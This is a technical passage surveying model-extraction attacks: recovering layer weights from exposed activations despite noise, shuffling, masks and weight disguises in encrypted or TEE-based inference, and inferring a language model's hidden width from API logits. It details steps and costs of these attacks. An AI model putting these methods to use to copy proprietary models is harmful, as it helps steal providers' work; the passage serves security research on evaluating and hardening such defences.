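In the opening example with σ = 0.01, the weakest direction has a true component of about −1. Least squares has an expected squared error of 2 in this direction. Truncation sets the component to zero, which gives a squared error of about 1. Ridge regression with λ = 0.0001 keeps a third of the component and has an expected squared error of about 0.67. None of these is a good estimate of w₂, and the best λ depends on the size of the true component, which the observer does not know.

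A threshold that is too low lets in noise, and one that is too high discards real information. Li and colleagues got their most accurate weights with an intermediate threshold. Held-out pairs can help the observer choose a threshold, but not in directions where those pairs hardly vary. Exact recovery requires inputs that vary more in those directions.

### When rounding gives the exact value

Rounding can make an approximate solution exact if the true values lie on a known grid. Suppose all weights are multiples of 0.1 and the observer estimates one as 0.33. If the error is less than 0.05, the true weight must be 0.3. Collecting more input-output pairs reduces the error gradually, and once it is below half the grid spacing, rounding removes it completely.

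Random noise gives every weight some chance of being rounded to the wrong grid point. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 16.8 million weights. If half a grid step is six standard deviations of the error, the chance that at least one weight is rounded wrongly is about 3%. Reaching this accuracy takes about 14,400 pairs more than the minimum of 4,096 for inputs like those in the table and output noise as large as ten grid steps.

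The observer can also round the outputs before solving. Kim and Lee used rounding against SAFHIRE, where encryption adds noise to every value the client decrypts. The true values are multiples of 1/p, with p typically 2⁸, 2¹² or 2¹⁶, and decryption works correctly only if the noise is smaller than half of 1/p. A client that rounds each value to the nearest multiple therefore gets the layer's exact output. This explains why the attack had zero error on all 21 layers of the ResNet-20, and why the shape of the noise distribution made no difference.

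Kim and Lee also proved that the half-step limit is tight. With a step of 0.1, a reading of 0.36 could come from 0.3 with an error of 0.06 or from 0.4 with an error of −0.04. If errors above half a step are possible, no rule can always choose correctly from a single reading. Repeated readings with fresh noise can still show which value is more likely.

### Layers in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic

Many models store weights as 8-bit integers multiplied by a scale, often with one scale per output. The integers run up to 127, so if the largest weight for an output is 0.08, the step between adjacent values is 0.08/127, or about 0.00063. The observer may not know the scale, but accurate weight estimates will cluster around its multiples. A 4-bit format has far fewer values, so its steps are larger and rounding can correct larger errors.

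When a layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs, it normally adds the products as 32-bit integers without rounding. An observer who can read these sums has exact equations for the weights, and can solve them in ordinary arithmetic, round the answers to integers and check that the integers reproduce every output.

If the layer then rounds its outputs to 8 bits, the rounding error acts as noise. If the outputs range from −6 to 6, the step is 6/127 and the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.014. For inputs like those in the table and a weight step of 0.00063, 16,384 pairs would put about 1% of the weights on the wrong grid point. With 65,536 pairs, we would expect fewer than one wrong weight in the whole layer. This calculation assumes rounding errors behave like independent noise, which is reasonable when the outputs vary over many steps.

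Repeating an input does not reduce rounding errors, because the same input gives the same error each time. The same is true of noise that a server computes from the input to try to prevent averaging. In both cases, the observer needs different inputs.

The 16-bit formats place numbers closer together near zero. In bfloat16, which is common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 differ by 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078. Rounding errors in outputs of this size have a standard deviation of about 0.0023, and using 16,384 input-output pairs reduces the error in the weights to about 0.00002.

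For a weight near 0.02, half a bfloat16 step is about 0.00006, so rounding gives the stored number about 99.7% of the time. For a weight near 0.0001, half a step is only about 0.00000024, and rounding will usually give the wrong number. The float16 format has steps an eighth as large for both outputs and weights, so the proportion of weights recovered correctly hardly changes. An observer can therefore recover most large weights bit for bit but will miss many small ones. Errors this small barely affect the layer's output.

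### BAYHENN's random weights

A provider might deliberately add noise to make recovery harder. Xie, Wu and Sun (2019), in *BAYHENN*, proposed doing this for linear-only encryption by replacing the usual network with a Bayesian one, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. At the start of each inference, the server draws several complete sets of weights from these distributions. The client receives a separate output for each set at every layer and averages the final predictions.

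The system was fast, as linear-only encryption usually is, and lost little accuracy. GAZELLE, the fastest earlier system in the comparison, used an ordinary network.

| Task | Accuracy: ordinary network | Accuracy: BAYHENN | Delay: GAZELLE | Delay: BAYHENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.05% | 98.93% | 6.29 s | 1.36 s |
| Breast cancer images | 83.58% | 83.36% | 21.64 s | 4.17 s |

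The digit network used four sets of weights per inference. These experiments measured speed and accuracy but did not test resistance to an attack. Xie and colleagues instead argued for security by analogy with learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Much of modern encryption relies on the assumption that this problem is hard.

The problem is hard because its equations use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. An approximate solution gives an attacker little information, and least squares doesn't work. However, the outputs that BAYHENN's client decrypts have not wrapped around, since otherwise the network would give wrong answers, and errors in ordinary linear equations average out.

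*Learning Model with Error* (Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2020) refuted BAYHENN's security claim both theoretically and experimentally. A client that follows the protocol can recover all the parameters of a single-layer BAYHENN model. For deeper models, a client that breaks the protocol or makes more queries can recover a network as good as the Bayesian one. Wong and colleagues concluded that the hardness of learning with errors does not extend to this kind of noise.

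The error formulas show why the protection is weak. For one output of a dense layer, let the weights have means m and independent variances vⱼ, and let the bias have mean m₀ and variance v₀. For a known input a, the client sees a value with mean m·a + m₀ and variance

v₀ + Σ vⱼaⱼ²

Least squares on many such values gives the means. The squared differences between the observed and predicted outputs then form a second linear system, with aⱼ² as the inputs and the variances as the unknowns. If a weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the bias has no noise, sending the matching unit vector in 100 inferences with four draws each determines the sum of the weight's mean and the bias to within about 0.005.

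Convolutional layers are even more exposed. Each draw stays fixed during an inference, and a 5 × 5 kernel on a 28 × 28 image gives at least 576 equations for 26 unknowns. If the image is varied enough, the client can therefore solve for each drawn kernel separately, without error from the randomness between draws.

### Adding noise to the outputs

SAFHIRE claims that noise in the outputs, together with shuffling, provides differential privacy, which guarantees that a small change to the input has only a limited effect on the probabilities of the possible responses. Kim and Lee showed that the noise cannot provide this guarantee. If two outputs differ by at least one grid step and the noise is always below half a step, their possible responses do not overlap, so a single response distinguishes them. Protecting the weights would also require a different guarantee, one that hides the difference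 between two models rather than between two inputs to the same model.

The server could add more noise than decryption requires. Kim and Lee tested this by adding noise to every convolution in two CIFAR-10 networks, with values on a grid of step 1/256. They also tried to identify which of 20 separately trained ResNet-20 models had produced the noisy responses. The noise limit below is given as a multiple of half a grid step. The error is the largest error in each column of weights, averaged over the columns.

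| Noise limit | Error in ResNet-20 weights | Models identified | ResNet-20 accuracy | ResNet-56 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 20 of 20 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1 of 20 | 59.0% | 48.9% |
| 5,000 | 6.34 | 1 of 20 | 10.1% | 10.0% |

At the lowest of these noise levels, the networks were as accurate as without added noise, but the attacker could still identify every model. Noise strong enough to prevent identification also ruined the predictions. Accuracy was measured on only 200 to 300 test images, but the drops are much larger than sampling error. In a smaller test with 20 images, a ResNet-50 with 53 convolutions became unusable when the noise was 30 to 70 times half a step, apparently because noise builds up from layer to layer.

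Kim and Lee conclude that no noise level defeats the attack while keeping the model usable. That is true of identifying a model, but copying its weights is harder. An error of 0.11 is about 56 times half a grid step. Without shuffling, averaging it down to half a step would take about 3,200 repetitions of each query, or 18 million queries for the whole ResNet-20 instead of 5,712. Noise that doesn't measurably reduce accuracy can therefore greatly increase the number of queries needed for exact copying.

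Noise does not make copying impossible, since doubling it only quadruples the number of repetitions needed. In Kim and Lee's test with noise at 1,000 times half a step, averaging five responses reduced the mean error from 0.92 to 0.38. Noise on a language model's final logits also limits the precision of what can be recovered, but does not prevent recovery entirely. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered final projection grew in proportion to the noise. An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging over as many queries as the provider allows, while an ordinary user has to accept it in each answer.

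## Permuted, scaled and masked activations

A provider who cannot stop an observer from seeing activations can still disguise them. How well this works depends on which part of the layer's equation the disguise hides and whether the disguise changes between queries. In this section the equation is Y = XW, where the rows of X and Y are the true inputs and outputs, and W has one row per input feature and one column per output feature. The equation omits the bias except where it matters.

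### Disguises that stay the same

Suppose the system multiplies every input vector by a secret invertible matrix A and every output vector by a secret invertible matrix B. The observer records XA and YB, which satisfy

(XA)(A⁻¹WB) = YB

Least squares therefore returns A⁻¹WB. It needs no more pairs than before, because multiplying by A does not change the rank of X. A permutation matrix A reorders the input channels, and a diagonal A multiplies each channel by its own factor. The table below shows the effect of fixed disguises on the layer with weights (2, −1) and bias 3, which returns 5 for the input (1, 0).

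| Disguise | Recorded input | Recorded output | Weights and bias recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 5 | (2, −1) and 3 |
| Swap the two inputs | (0, 1) | 5 | (−1, 2) and 3 |
| Multiply the inputs by 2 and 5, and the output by 10 | (2, 0) | 50 | (10, −2) and 30 |
| Add 4 and 7 to the inputs | (5, 7) | 5 | (2, −1) and 2 |

A fixed additive mask gives the least protection, since it changes only the bias.

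With per-channel factors, the recovered weight from input j to output k is the true weight multiplied by bₖ/aⱼ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this leaves 8,191 unknown numbers, compared with 16.8 million weights. The observer may not need to find them if a ReLU separates two layers, and the outputs of the first and the inputs of the second carry the same positive factors. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so the factors cancel in the copied network. This doesn't work for GELU and SiLU, because doubling their input doesn't double their output. But an observer who records both the input and the output of such a function has only two unknown factors per channel, which a few recorded values determine.

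The weights gain little protection if the system multiplies each output vector by a new secret number and leaves the inputs unchanged. The ratios between the outputs of one query are still correct, and each ratio gives a linear equation in the weights. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, 4,097 independent queries determine all the weights up to a single common factor, which is only one more query than without the scaling. Using a new factor for every channel and every query is much stronger, because each query then adds at least as many unknowns as equations, but it still doesn't hide which values are zero.

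### A new permutation for every vector

Many systems with linear-only encryption shuffle each activation vector with a new random permutation before showing it to the client. The client can still compute the nonlinear layers, because ReLU and GELU treat each entry separately, and the totals that softmax and LayerNorm also use do not depend on the order. The server then restores the original order. Li and colleagues note that shuffling and reordering need no extra messages, so the defence adds almost no overhead.

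Each row of the recorded input matrix now has the channels in a different order, so the rows no longer form one linear system. Guessing the orders is infeasible because a vector of only 100 entries has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

Shuffling hides the position of each value but not the value itself. If two vectors are nearly equal before shuffling, the client can match their entries by pairing the nearest values. For example, if it sees (2.00, 0.50, −1.20) and (−1.19, 2.02, 0.51), it pairs 2.00 with 2.02, 0.50 with 0.51, and −1.20 with −1.19, then rearranges the second vector to match the first. The client still doesn't know the true order of either vector. But after it does the same for all the other vectors, every row has the same unknown order, so the shuffling is reduced to a fixed permutation and least squares works again.

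A client normally cannot produce nearly equal activations at will, because a language model accepts only whole tokens. Li and colleagues obtained them from rounding in the encryption protocol. The protocol stores values with a fixed number of binary digits and shortens them after each multiplication, which adds a random error in the last digit. With 18 binary digits after the point, the error is 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000004. Sending the same prompt repeatedly therefore gives slightly different activations, even though the client follows the protocol exactly.

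Matching with 18 binary digits let the client correctly place an average of 2,046 of the 2,048 entries in the widest layer's input for Pythia-70m, a small open language model. With 14 binary digits, the rounding errors were larger and the average fell to 2,004. Most mistakes did little harm, because the client confuses two entries only when their values are close.

### Why the reordered weights compute the same function

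Let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be the unknown orders of the activations before, between and after two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂. The client recovers

W₁′ = π₁⁻¹W₁π₂ and W₂′ = π₂⁻¹W₂π₃

Feeding the reordered input xπ₁ into the first recovered layer gives

(xπ₁)(π₁⁻¹W₁π₂) = xW₁π₂

which is the true output in a different order. The nonlinearity g keeps that order, so the second layer receives g(xW₁)π₂ and returns

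g(xW₁)π₂π₂⁻¹W₂π₃ = g(xW₁)W₂π₃

The permutation between the layers cancels, so the result is again the true output in a different order. The same argument applies to any number of layers, as long as the columns of each recovered matrix have the same order as the rows of the next. Li and colleagues ensure this by using the orders from one reference query at every depth. Any learned scales and shifts in the nonlinear layers must follow the same order as the values they act on.

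### Near-equal inputs make the equations unstable

The similarity that makes the vectors easy to match also makes the equations hard to solve. If all the rows of X are nearly the same vector, one singular value is very large and the others depend only on the small differences between rows. For example, X might have 32,768 rows of 2,048 entries, with values of about 1 and independent variations of about 2⁻¹⁸. Its largest singular value is then about 8,200 and its smallest about 0.0005, so its condition number is about 16 million.

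More precise arithmetic therefore makes the matching more accurate, but it also makes the vectors more alike. Li and colleagues usually got better weights with more digits, but in some cases 14 digits gave smaller errors than 18 because the inputs were more varied at 14 digits.

To deal with the instability, they used 16 times as many queries as the largest layer dimension (32,768 for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2), then dropped every singular value smaller than the largest one divided by 10⁷. Of the divisors they compared, from 10⁵ to 10⁹, 10⁷ gave the most accurate weights in most cases. They estimated that the queries would cost under one dollar per model at commercial prices, since each reply could be a single word.

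The recovered weights mostly differed from the true ones by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². Errors were larger for GPT-2 than for Pythia-70m, and generally larger for layers with more inputs. Li and colleagues then assembled complete models and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the text better.

| Version of the model | Perplexity for Pythia-70m | Perplexity for GPT-2 |
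|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered weights | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered weights after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The recovered models were clearly worse than the originals, so the recovery was not exact, but fine-tuning for at most six minutes removed nearly all of the difference. Some of the improvement must come from the new training rather than the stolen weights, although six minutes would not be enough to train GPT-2 to this level from scratch. Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as models grow.

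The attack needed near-equal inputs because the client could choose only prompts. A client that can send any vector to a layer, as in SAFHIRE, does not need them.

### Fresh additive masks

An additive mask replaces an activation x with x + r. If r is fresh and uniformly random, and the arithmetic wraps around, the result contains no information about x. Modulo 16, for example, a recorded 1 could be 5 + 12, 9 + 8 or any of 14 other sums, all equally likely. Refael and colleagues prove the same for vectors of any length. Without the wraparound, the mask would only add noise to the recorded inputs, and an observer who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

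The difficulty is removing the mask afterwards. A GPU that receives x + r returns

(x + r)W = xW + rW

and the TEE has to subtract rW. Computing rW takes as much work as computing xW, which the TEE wanted to avoid. The TEE can compute rW before the query arrives, but it then needs a new stored result for every mask it uses.

Saini and colleagues measured the time to first token on LLaMA-3 8B using the TransLinkGuard design, which masks and shuffles the input to one of the feed-forward matrices in each block. For a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks computed on demand and 3.61 seconds with masks built from a small stored table.

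### Masks from a small stored table

The faster method stores K masks n₁, …, n_K together with their effects n₁W, …, n_KW. For each query, the TEE draws random coefficients α₁, …, α_K and uses

r = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

The effect rW is the same combination of the stored effects, so the TEE does not need the large matrix. For one layer of LLaMA-3 8B with K = 10, this reduced memory from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB and computation time from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds.

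Every mask now lies in a space of K dimensions. Suppose vectors have three entries, K = 1, and every mask is a multiple of, say, (1, 2, 1). The observer records (x₁ + α, x₂ + 2α, x₃ + α). The first entry minus the third is x₁ − x₃, and the second minus twice the first is x₂ − 2x₁. Neither contains α, so the mask hides only one of the three dimensions. In the LLaMA layer, which has 14,336 inputs, ten stored masks leave 14,326 dimensions unmasked. Wraparound does not prevent this, because the same linear algebra works modulo a prime.

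The observer can detect this without knowing K. If the underlying activation is zero, the recorded vectors are only masks, and their rank rises with each new vector until it reaches K and stops rising. An observer who cannot force the activation to zero could instead repeat a prompt and subtract two masked copies of the same activation. This leaves the difference of two masks, which lies in the same space as the masks.

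Saini and colleagues tested the weakness in simulations where the attacker could choose the TEE's inputs. Their attack first learned the space of the masks, then removed it from the recorded values to find the secret permutation and the weights. It succeeded every time with K samples of the masks and never with fewer. Recovering one layer's secrets took about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected system.

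These results apply to a version of TransLinkGuard that reuses stored masks, and do not show that fresh masks fail. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) also precomputes the effect of a mask, for convolutional layers, so its protection too depends on not reusing masks.

Saini and colleagues also tried two repairs. Using a random subset of the stored masks for each query only increased the number of samples the attack needed, because the subsets together span the same space. Storing more masks lengthened the attack in proportion. A table that covered all 14,336 dimensions would be 4.5 times the size of the weight matrix it was meant to replace.

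Soter, another TEE system, has the same weakness in its defence against tampering. It checks the GPU's work by mixing in test inputs whose answers it knows, which it builds from ten stored vectors. Saini and colleagues recovered the space these vectors span and could then reliably distinguish the tests from real data, so an attacker could falsify the real results and leave the test results correct.

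### Disguising the weights instead

A GPU outside the protected area needs some matrix to multiply by, and the device owner can read it. Many designs therefore disguise W itself. Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are special cases of

(W + S + L)DΠ

where S has few nonzero entries, L has low rank, D multiplies each column by a factor, and Π reorders the columns. The TEE can undo each of these changes cheaply. A dense random matrix added to W would hide it much better, but removing its effect would cost as much as the original multiplication.

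The formula leaves the directions of W's columns largely visible. Reordering and scaling do not change a column's direction, S changes only a few of its entries, and L affects only a few dimensions. Zhou and colleagues combined this information with the public model that the owner had fine-tuned to make the secret one, several differently disguised versions of the weights, and at most 1% of the training data. When the weights were disguised with the full formula, their copies averaged 90.0% accuracy on ten combinations of model and task. An attacker with the true weights would have reached 91.1%, and an attacker with only the public model and the same data would have reached 62.5%.

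They then proposed a stronger disguise that also mixes rows and columns with each other. It took about as long to run as an earlier scheme and reduced the copies' accuracy to 62.2%. They tested it only against the attack designed for the old formula, so the result does not show how well it would withstand an attack designed for the new one.

ArrowCloak, one of the seven schemes, tries to hide the column directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* shows that this rank-1 addition appears as the largest singular component of the disguised matrix. The attack removes it and then matches the columns to those of the public model, with at least 99.92% matched correctly in six tests. Without querying the protected model, the attack reconstructed three classifiers that gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5% of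 inputs.

Adding more secret vectors weakens the attack but increases the computation the disguise requires. On a BERT model with 768 dimensions, agreement was still 95.5% with 64 vectors. With 512 vectors, it fell to 48.1%, but the TEE then needed about as much arithmetic as computing all the protected matrix products itself. As described, both this attack and Zhou and colleagues' attack need a related public model, so neither directly applies to a model that its owner trained from scratch.

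### SLIP's split of the weights

SLIP combines its split of the weight matrix, W = W_C + W_D, with fresh masks on the activations. The trusted machine keeps W_C, which contains the k largest singular components, and the untrusted machine uses W_D to do most of the computation. For an activation a, the trusted machine sends a + r, where r is the mask, and receives (a + r)W_D. It subtracts the stored product rW_D, adds aW_C, and applies the nonlinearity. Computing aW_C takes little computation because W_C has rank k.

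In a simulation of a simplified Llama 2 with only feed-forward layers, a third of which were split, the trusted machine did 1.5% of the operations. The untrusted machine took 150 milliseconds, sending data took 71 milliseconds, and the trusted machine took less than 1. These figures do not include preparing the masks. Each use of a split layer needs a new mask and its own stored product, which the trusted machine must compute in advance. Drawing masks from a small table would avoid computing a new product for each use, but would recreate the weakness that Saini and colleagues exploited. They list SLIP among the systems that mask data and offload work, but did not attack it.

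Jain and colleagues prove that an untrusted machine that follows the protocol learns nothing from the masked messages beyond the model's input, its final output and W_D. They also add random checks to detect a machine that returns false results. They assume in the proof that the split is safe, meaning W_D gives an attacker no real advantage over someone who can only query the model.

Refael and colleagues present that assumption as a hypothesis and support it with experiments. Removing fewer than ten singular components from certain layers in a single block could raise perplexity from around 10 to the thousands. When the untrusted machine held 92 to 97.5% of Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, fine-tuning did not restore the model's performance, though restoration became easier when more of the model was exposed.

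SLIP's split of the matrix also reveals some information. Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the trusted machine keeps the component with singular value 3. The exposed part then has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so an attacker can tell that the missing part acts only from the first input to the first output, and only its size is unknown. Refael and colleagues show that an attacker can recover a single secret component with a few queries, so they require at least two. More generally, hiding k components of a full-rank square matrix leaves k² unknown numbers, or 100 for k = 10, however wide the layer is. This is a reason not to assume that the split is safe, but it does not break SLIP by itself, because an attacker would have to find these numbers for all the split layers together.

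Split layers also need to be next to each other, as they were in the fine-tuning tests, which split every layer in whole blocks. In the procedure that Refael and colleagues published in 2024, the trusted machine sends a split layer's output unmasked if the next layer is not split. If the previous layer is not split either, the untrusted machine has already computed the split layer's true input. With both the input and the output, it can solve for W as if there were no masks.

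### Keeping one side of every layer hidden

Secret sharing can hide all intermediate values from both parties, but inference is tens of times slower than with linear-only encryption. This protection also relies on the client following the protocol, since the attacks in SEEK and MUSE work by changing the client's shares.

Li and colleagues suggest revealing softmax and GELU but keeping LayerNorm private. In a transformer, this hides either the input or the output of every linear layer. The extra delay should be small, because the slow step in LayerNorm, a reciprocal square root, happens only once per vector. Their argument shows that an observer can't solve for each layer separately, which is weaker than their conclusion that weight recovery is impossible. LayerNorm centres a vector and divides it by a single number. If an observer could see everything entering one layer and leaving the next,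 with only LayerNorm and no biases between them, the ratios of the outputs would still give linear equations for the merged layers. Attention and the residual stream make this harder in a real transformer, but this does not prove that the scheme is secure.

A TEE can also hide intermediate values by running several adjacent layers itself. If there is no nonlinearity between them, the observer can still solve for their product. Li and colleagues tested such a case in attention, where some protocols hide the values between two linear layers. They solved for the product of the value and output matrices in each attention head, with errors below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and below 0.14 for GPT-2. They did not solve for the product of the query and key matrices, because each GPT-2 head would have required solving for 768² (about 590,000) unknowns.

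With a nonlinearity between the hidden layers, the observer can't solve for the weights as a linear system and must use slower methods designed for whole networks. But the TEE has to do more of the computation, and the layers left outside it are still readable. Saini and colleagues consider this kind of partitioning flawed for both reasons.

Running the whole model on a GPU with its own protected area exposes no layer for an attacker to recover. Security then depends on the hardware rather than on algebraic obfuscation. The main limitation is availability. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports that mature support exists mostly on recent NVIDIA server chips, which does not help a provider whose model must run on a customer's phone or laptop. The model's final outputs also remain visible.

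### Why query limits are weak

Some early systems with linear-only encryption tried to protect the weights by limiting queries. This can work in principle, because fewer than d_in independent inputs cannot determine a layer with d_in inputs. But each token supplies an activation pair, so the limit has to count tokens rather than requests. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, each customer could process only a few pages of text.

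Even a per-account limit would not be enough if customers cooperated. As long as the weights stay the same, pairs from different accounts belong to the same system of equations, so the limit would have to cover all users together. Users who stay below the limit can still learn part of the layer, since 2,000 independent pairs determine its output for every combination of those 2,000 inputs.

Query limits are more useful when each query gives less information. Li and colleagues needed nearly equal vectors, so they could use only one per layer from each query, and their attack on Pythia-70m took 32,768 requests. A provider could notice one prompt repeated that many times. Noise can raise the number of requests much further, into the millions for the ResNet-20 that Kim and Lee tested. A limit could then prevent exact recovery without affecting ordinary users.

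## Reading the hidden width from outputs alone

When a language model runs behind an API, the vector that enters its last layer stays on the provider's servers, so an observer sees only the layer's outputs. The observer can still use a large collection of these outputs to find how many numbers the vector contains.

Let g(p) be the model's last hidden vector for the prompt p, and let h be its number of entries, the hidden width. The final projection W is a matrix with h columns and one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit:

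z = W g(p)

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width. The first LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each logit vector has 32,000 entries, but it depends on at most 8,192 numbers. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck, and two groups showed in March 2024 that it reveals the width.

### The rank of a matrix of logits

Suppose the observer collects the logit vectors for n prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors for the same prompts, then

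Q = WH

Every column of Q is a linear combination of the h columns of W, so the rank of Q is at most h, however many prompts the observer uses. The rank equals h if both W and H have rank h. If Qv = 0 for some vector v, then W(Hv) = 0, so Hv = 0 because the columns of W are linearly independent. Q and H therefore send the same vectors to zero, so they have the same rank, h.

H can have rank h only if there are at least h prompts and the hidden vectors do not all lie in a smaller subspace. If a model had two hidden entries and the second was always twice the first, Q would have rank 1 and the observer would conclude that the width was 1. Carlini and colleagues consider such failures very unlikely in practice and found only one clear case among the models they tested.

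### A model with one hidden number

If a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden width of 1, and the column (3, 2, −2) as its final projection, then all its logit vectors are multiples of that column. The table shows these vectors for three prompts, along with the log-probabilities, which an API would be more likely to return.

| Hidden number | Logits | Log-probabilities | Log-probabilities after centring |
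|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, −2) | (−0.32, −1.32, −5.32) | (2, 1, −3) |
| 2 | (6, 4, −4) | (−0.13, −2.13, −10.13) | (4, 2, −6) |
| −1 | (−3, −2, 2) | (−5.02, −4.02, −0.02) | (−2, −1, 3) |

The matrix of logits has one nonzero singular value, about 10.1, so its rank is 1. The log-probabilities, however, are not multiples of each other. The softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, which subtracts the same number from every logit of a prompt:

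log pᵢ = zᵢ − ln(e^z₁ + … + e^z_l)

This number is about 3.32 for the first prompt and 6.13 for the second. Each vector of log-probabilities is therefore a combination of the columns of W and the vector (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank from 1 to 2. In general, log-probabilities have rank h + 1 instead of h.

The observer can remove the extra direction by centring each vector, which means subtracting its mean from every entry. This cancels any number that was added to all the entries, so the centred vectors in the table are again multiples of a single vector. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this step to work with probabilities instead of logits. Centring would give a width that is one too small if (1, 1, …, 1) were a combination of the columns of W, but that is unlikely with a large vocabulary.

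### Finding the gap

With rounding errors, no singular value of Q is exactly zero, so the observer has to decide which ones to count. Carlini and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the logit vectors for more than h random prompts.
2. Compute the singular values of Q and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Divide each singular value by the next one, and find the position of the largest ratio. This position is the estimated width.

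For example, if the singular values are 210, 35, 8, 0.002 and 0.0015, the ratios are 6, 4.4, 4,000 and 1.3. The largest ratio comes after the third value, so the estimated width is 3. With ratios, the observer doesn't need to know the size of the rounding errors in advance.

The observer doesn't know h at the start, so they can't know how many prompts are enough. With too few, all the singular values are large and no gap appears. Carlini and colleagues showed this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of large singular values equalled the number of prompts when they used 1,024 or 1,536, but stayed at about 2,048 when they used 2,560 or 3,072. Finlayson and colleagues add prompts until the rank stops rising, and recommend collecting some extra outputs, such as 1,000 more than necessary.

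The observer can normally use the logits of any fixed set of more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, because leaving out rows of Q rarely reduces its rank while more than h remain. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, using 5,000 tokens reduces the data by a factor of 20. The smallest useful matrix has slightly more than h rows and h columns, so the number of logits needed grows with the square of the width, from about 1 million at a width of 1,024 to about 17 million at 4,096.

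The largest ratio can be in the wrong place if all the logit vectors share a large common part, because the first singular value may then be far bigger than the second. With singular values of 10,000, 20, 15, 0.5 and 0.4, the rule gives a width of 1, although the drop after the third value probably marks the true width. Checking all the singular values is therefore safer. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, had to replace the rule because their logits were too noisy and incomplete to give a clean gap.

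### Widths measured in 2024

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and then, with OpenAI's permission, on models available through its API. OpenAI had never confirmed the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002, but after the attack it confirmed that the method had recovered all three exactly.

| Model | True width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
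| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 |

Measuring ada's width cost $1 in API fees, and the two babbage models cost $2 each to measure. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the fees were $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those two widths too, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish them.

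The results for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B are one too low, which is within the stated uncertainty of 1. An observer could correct this error by assuming that designers choose round numbers. Only the result for GPT-2 Small needs a different explanation.

### GPT-2 Small's missing dimensions

To find out why 11 dimensions were missing, Carlini and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 10,000 prompts and examined its last hidden vectors directly. At the model's default precision, these vectors had only 757 distinguishable directions. When they repeated the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 appeared, but about a dozen had much smaller singular values than the rest.

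The model thus uses all its dimensions, but some so weakly that ordinary rounding errors hide them. The method measures the numerical rank of the hidden vectors, which in this model is smaller than their number of entries. Khilar reproduced the effect in a toy model by confining the hidden vectors to fewer dimensions, after which the attack returned the smaller number. An outside observer can't switch the provider's model to 64-bit arithmetic, so a recovered width is best read as the number of directions the model noticeably uses.

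### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden width without confirmation from OpenAI. They first tested their method on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at each model's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 output distributions from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo released that year, and the drop came between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values.

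They nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096, mainly because widths are traditionally powers of two. They also argued that faulty outputs can only make a model look wider, because a corrupted vector usually lies outside the model's subspace and adds one to the rank. If 504 of the collected outputs had been corrupted, a model of width 4,096 would have appeared to have width 4,600.

The guess is plausible but not well supported. Several widths in the table above are not powers of two, including the 1,536 of OpenAI's babbage-002, which is three times 512. The measured range contains 4,608, which is nine times 512, and a model of that width would explain the data without any corrupted outputs. Collecting twice as many outputs could have helped to decide. If a constant share of them were corrupted, the drop would have moved to about 5,100, whereas with a true width of 4,608 it would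 have stayed in place. Carlini and colleagues' figures don't settle the matter for outsiders, because the figures are unpublished and concern other versions of the model.

### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

One can also tell from the singular values which kind of normalization the model applies just before the final projection. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm centres its input, which removes one dimension. This doesn't normally change the measured width, because LayerNorm usually then adds a learned shift that restores the missing dimension.

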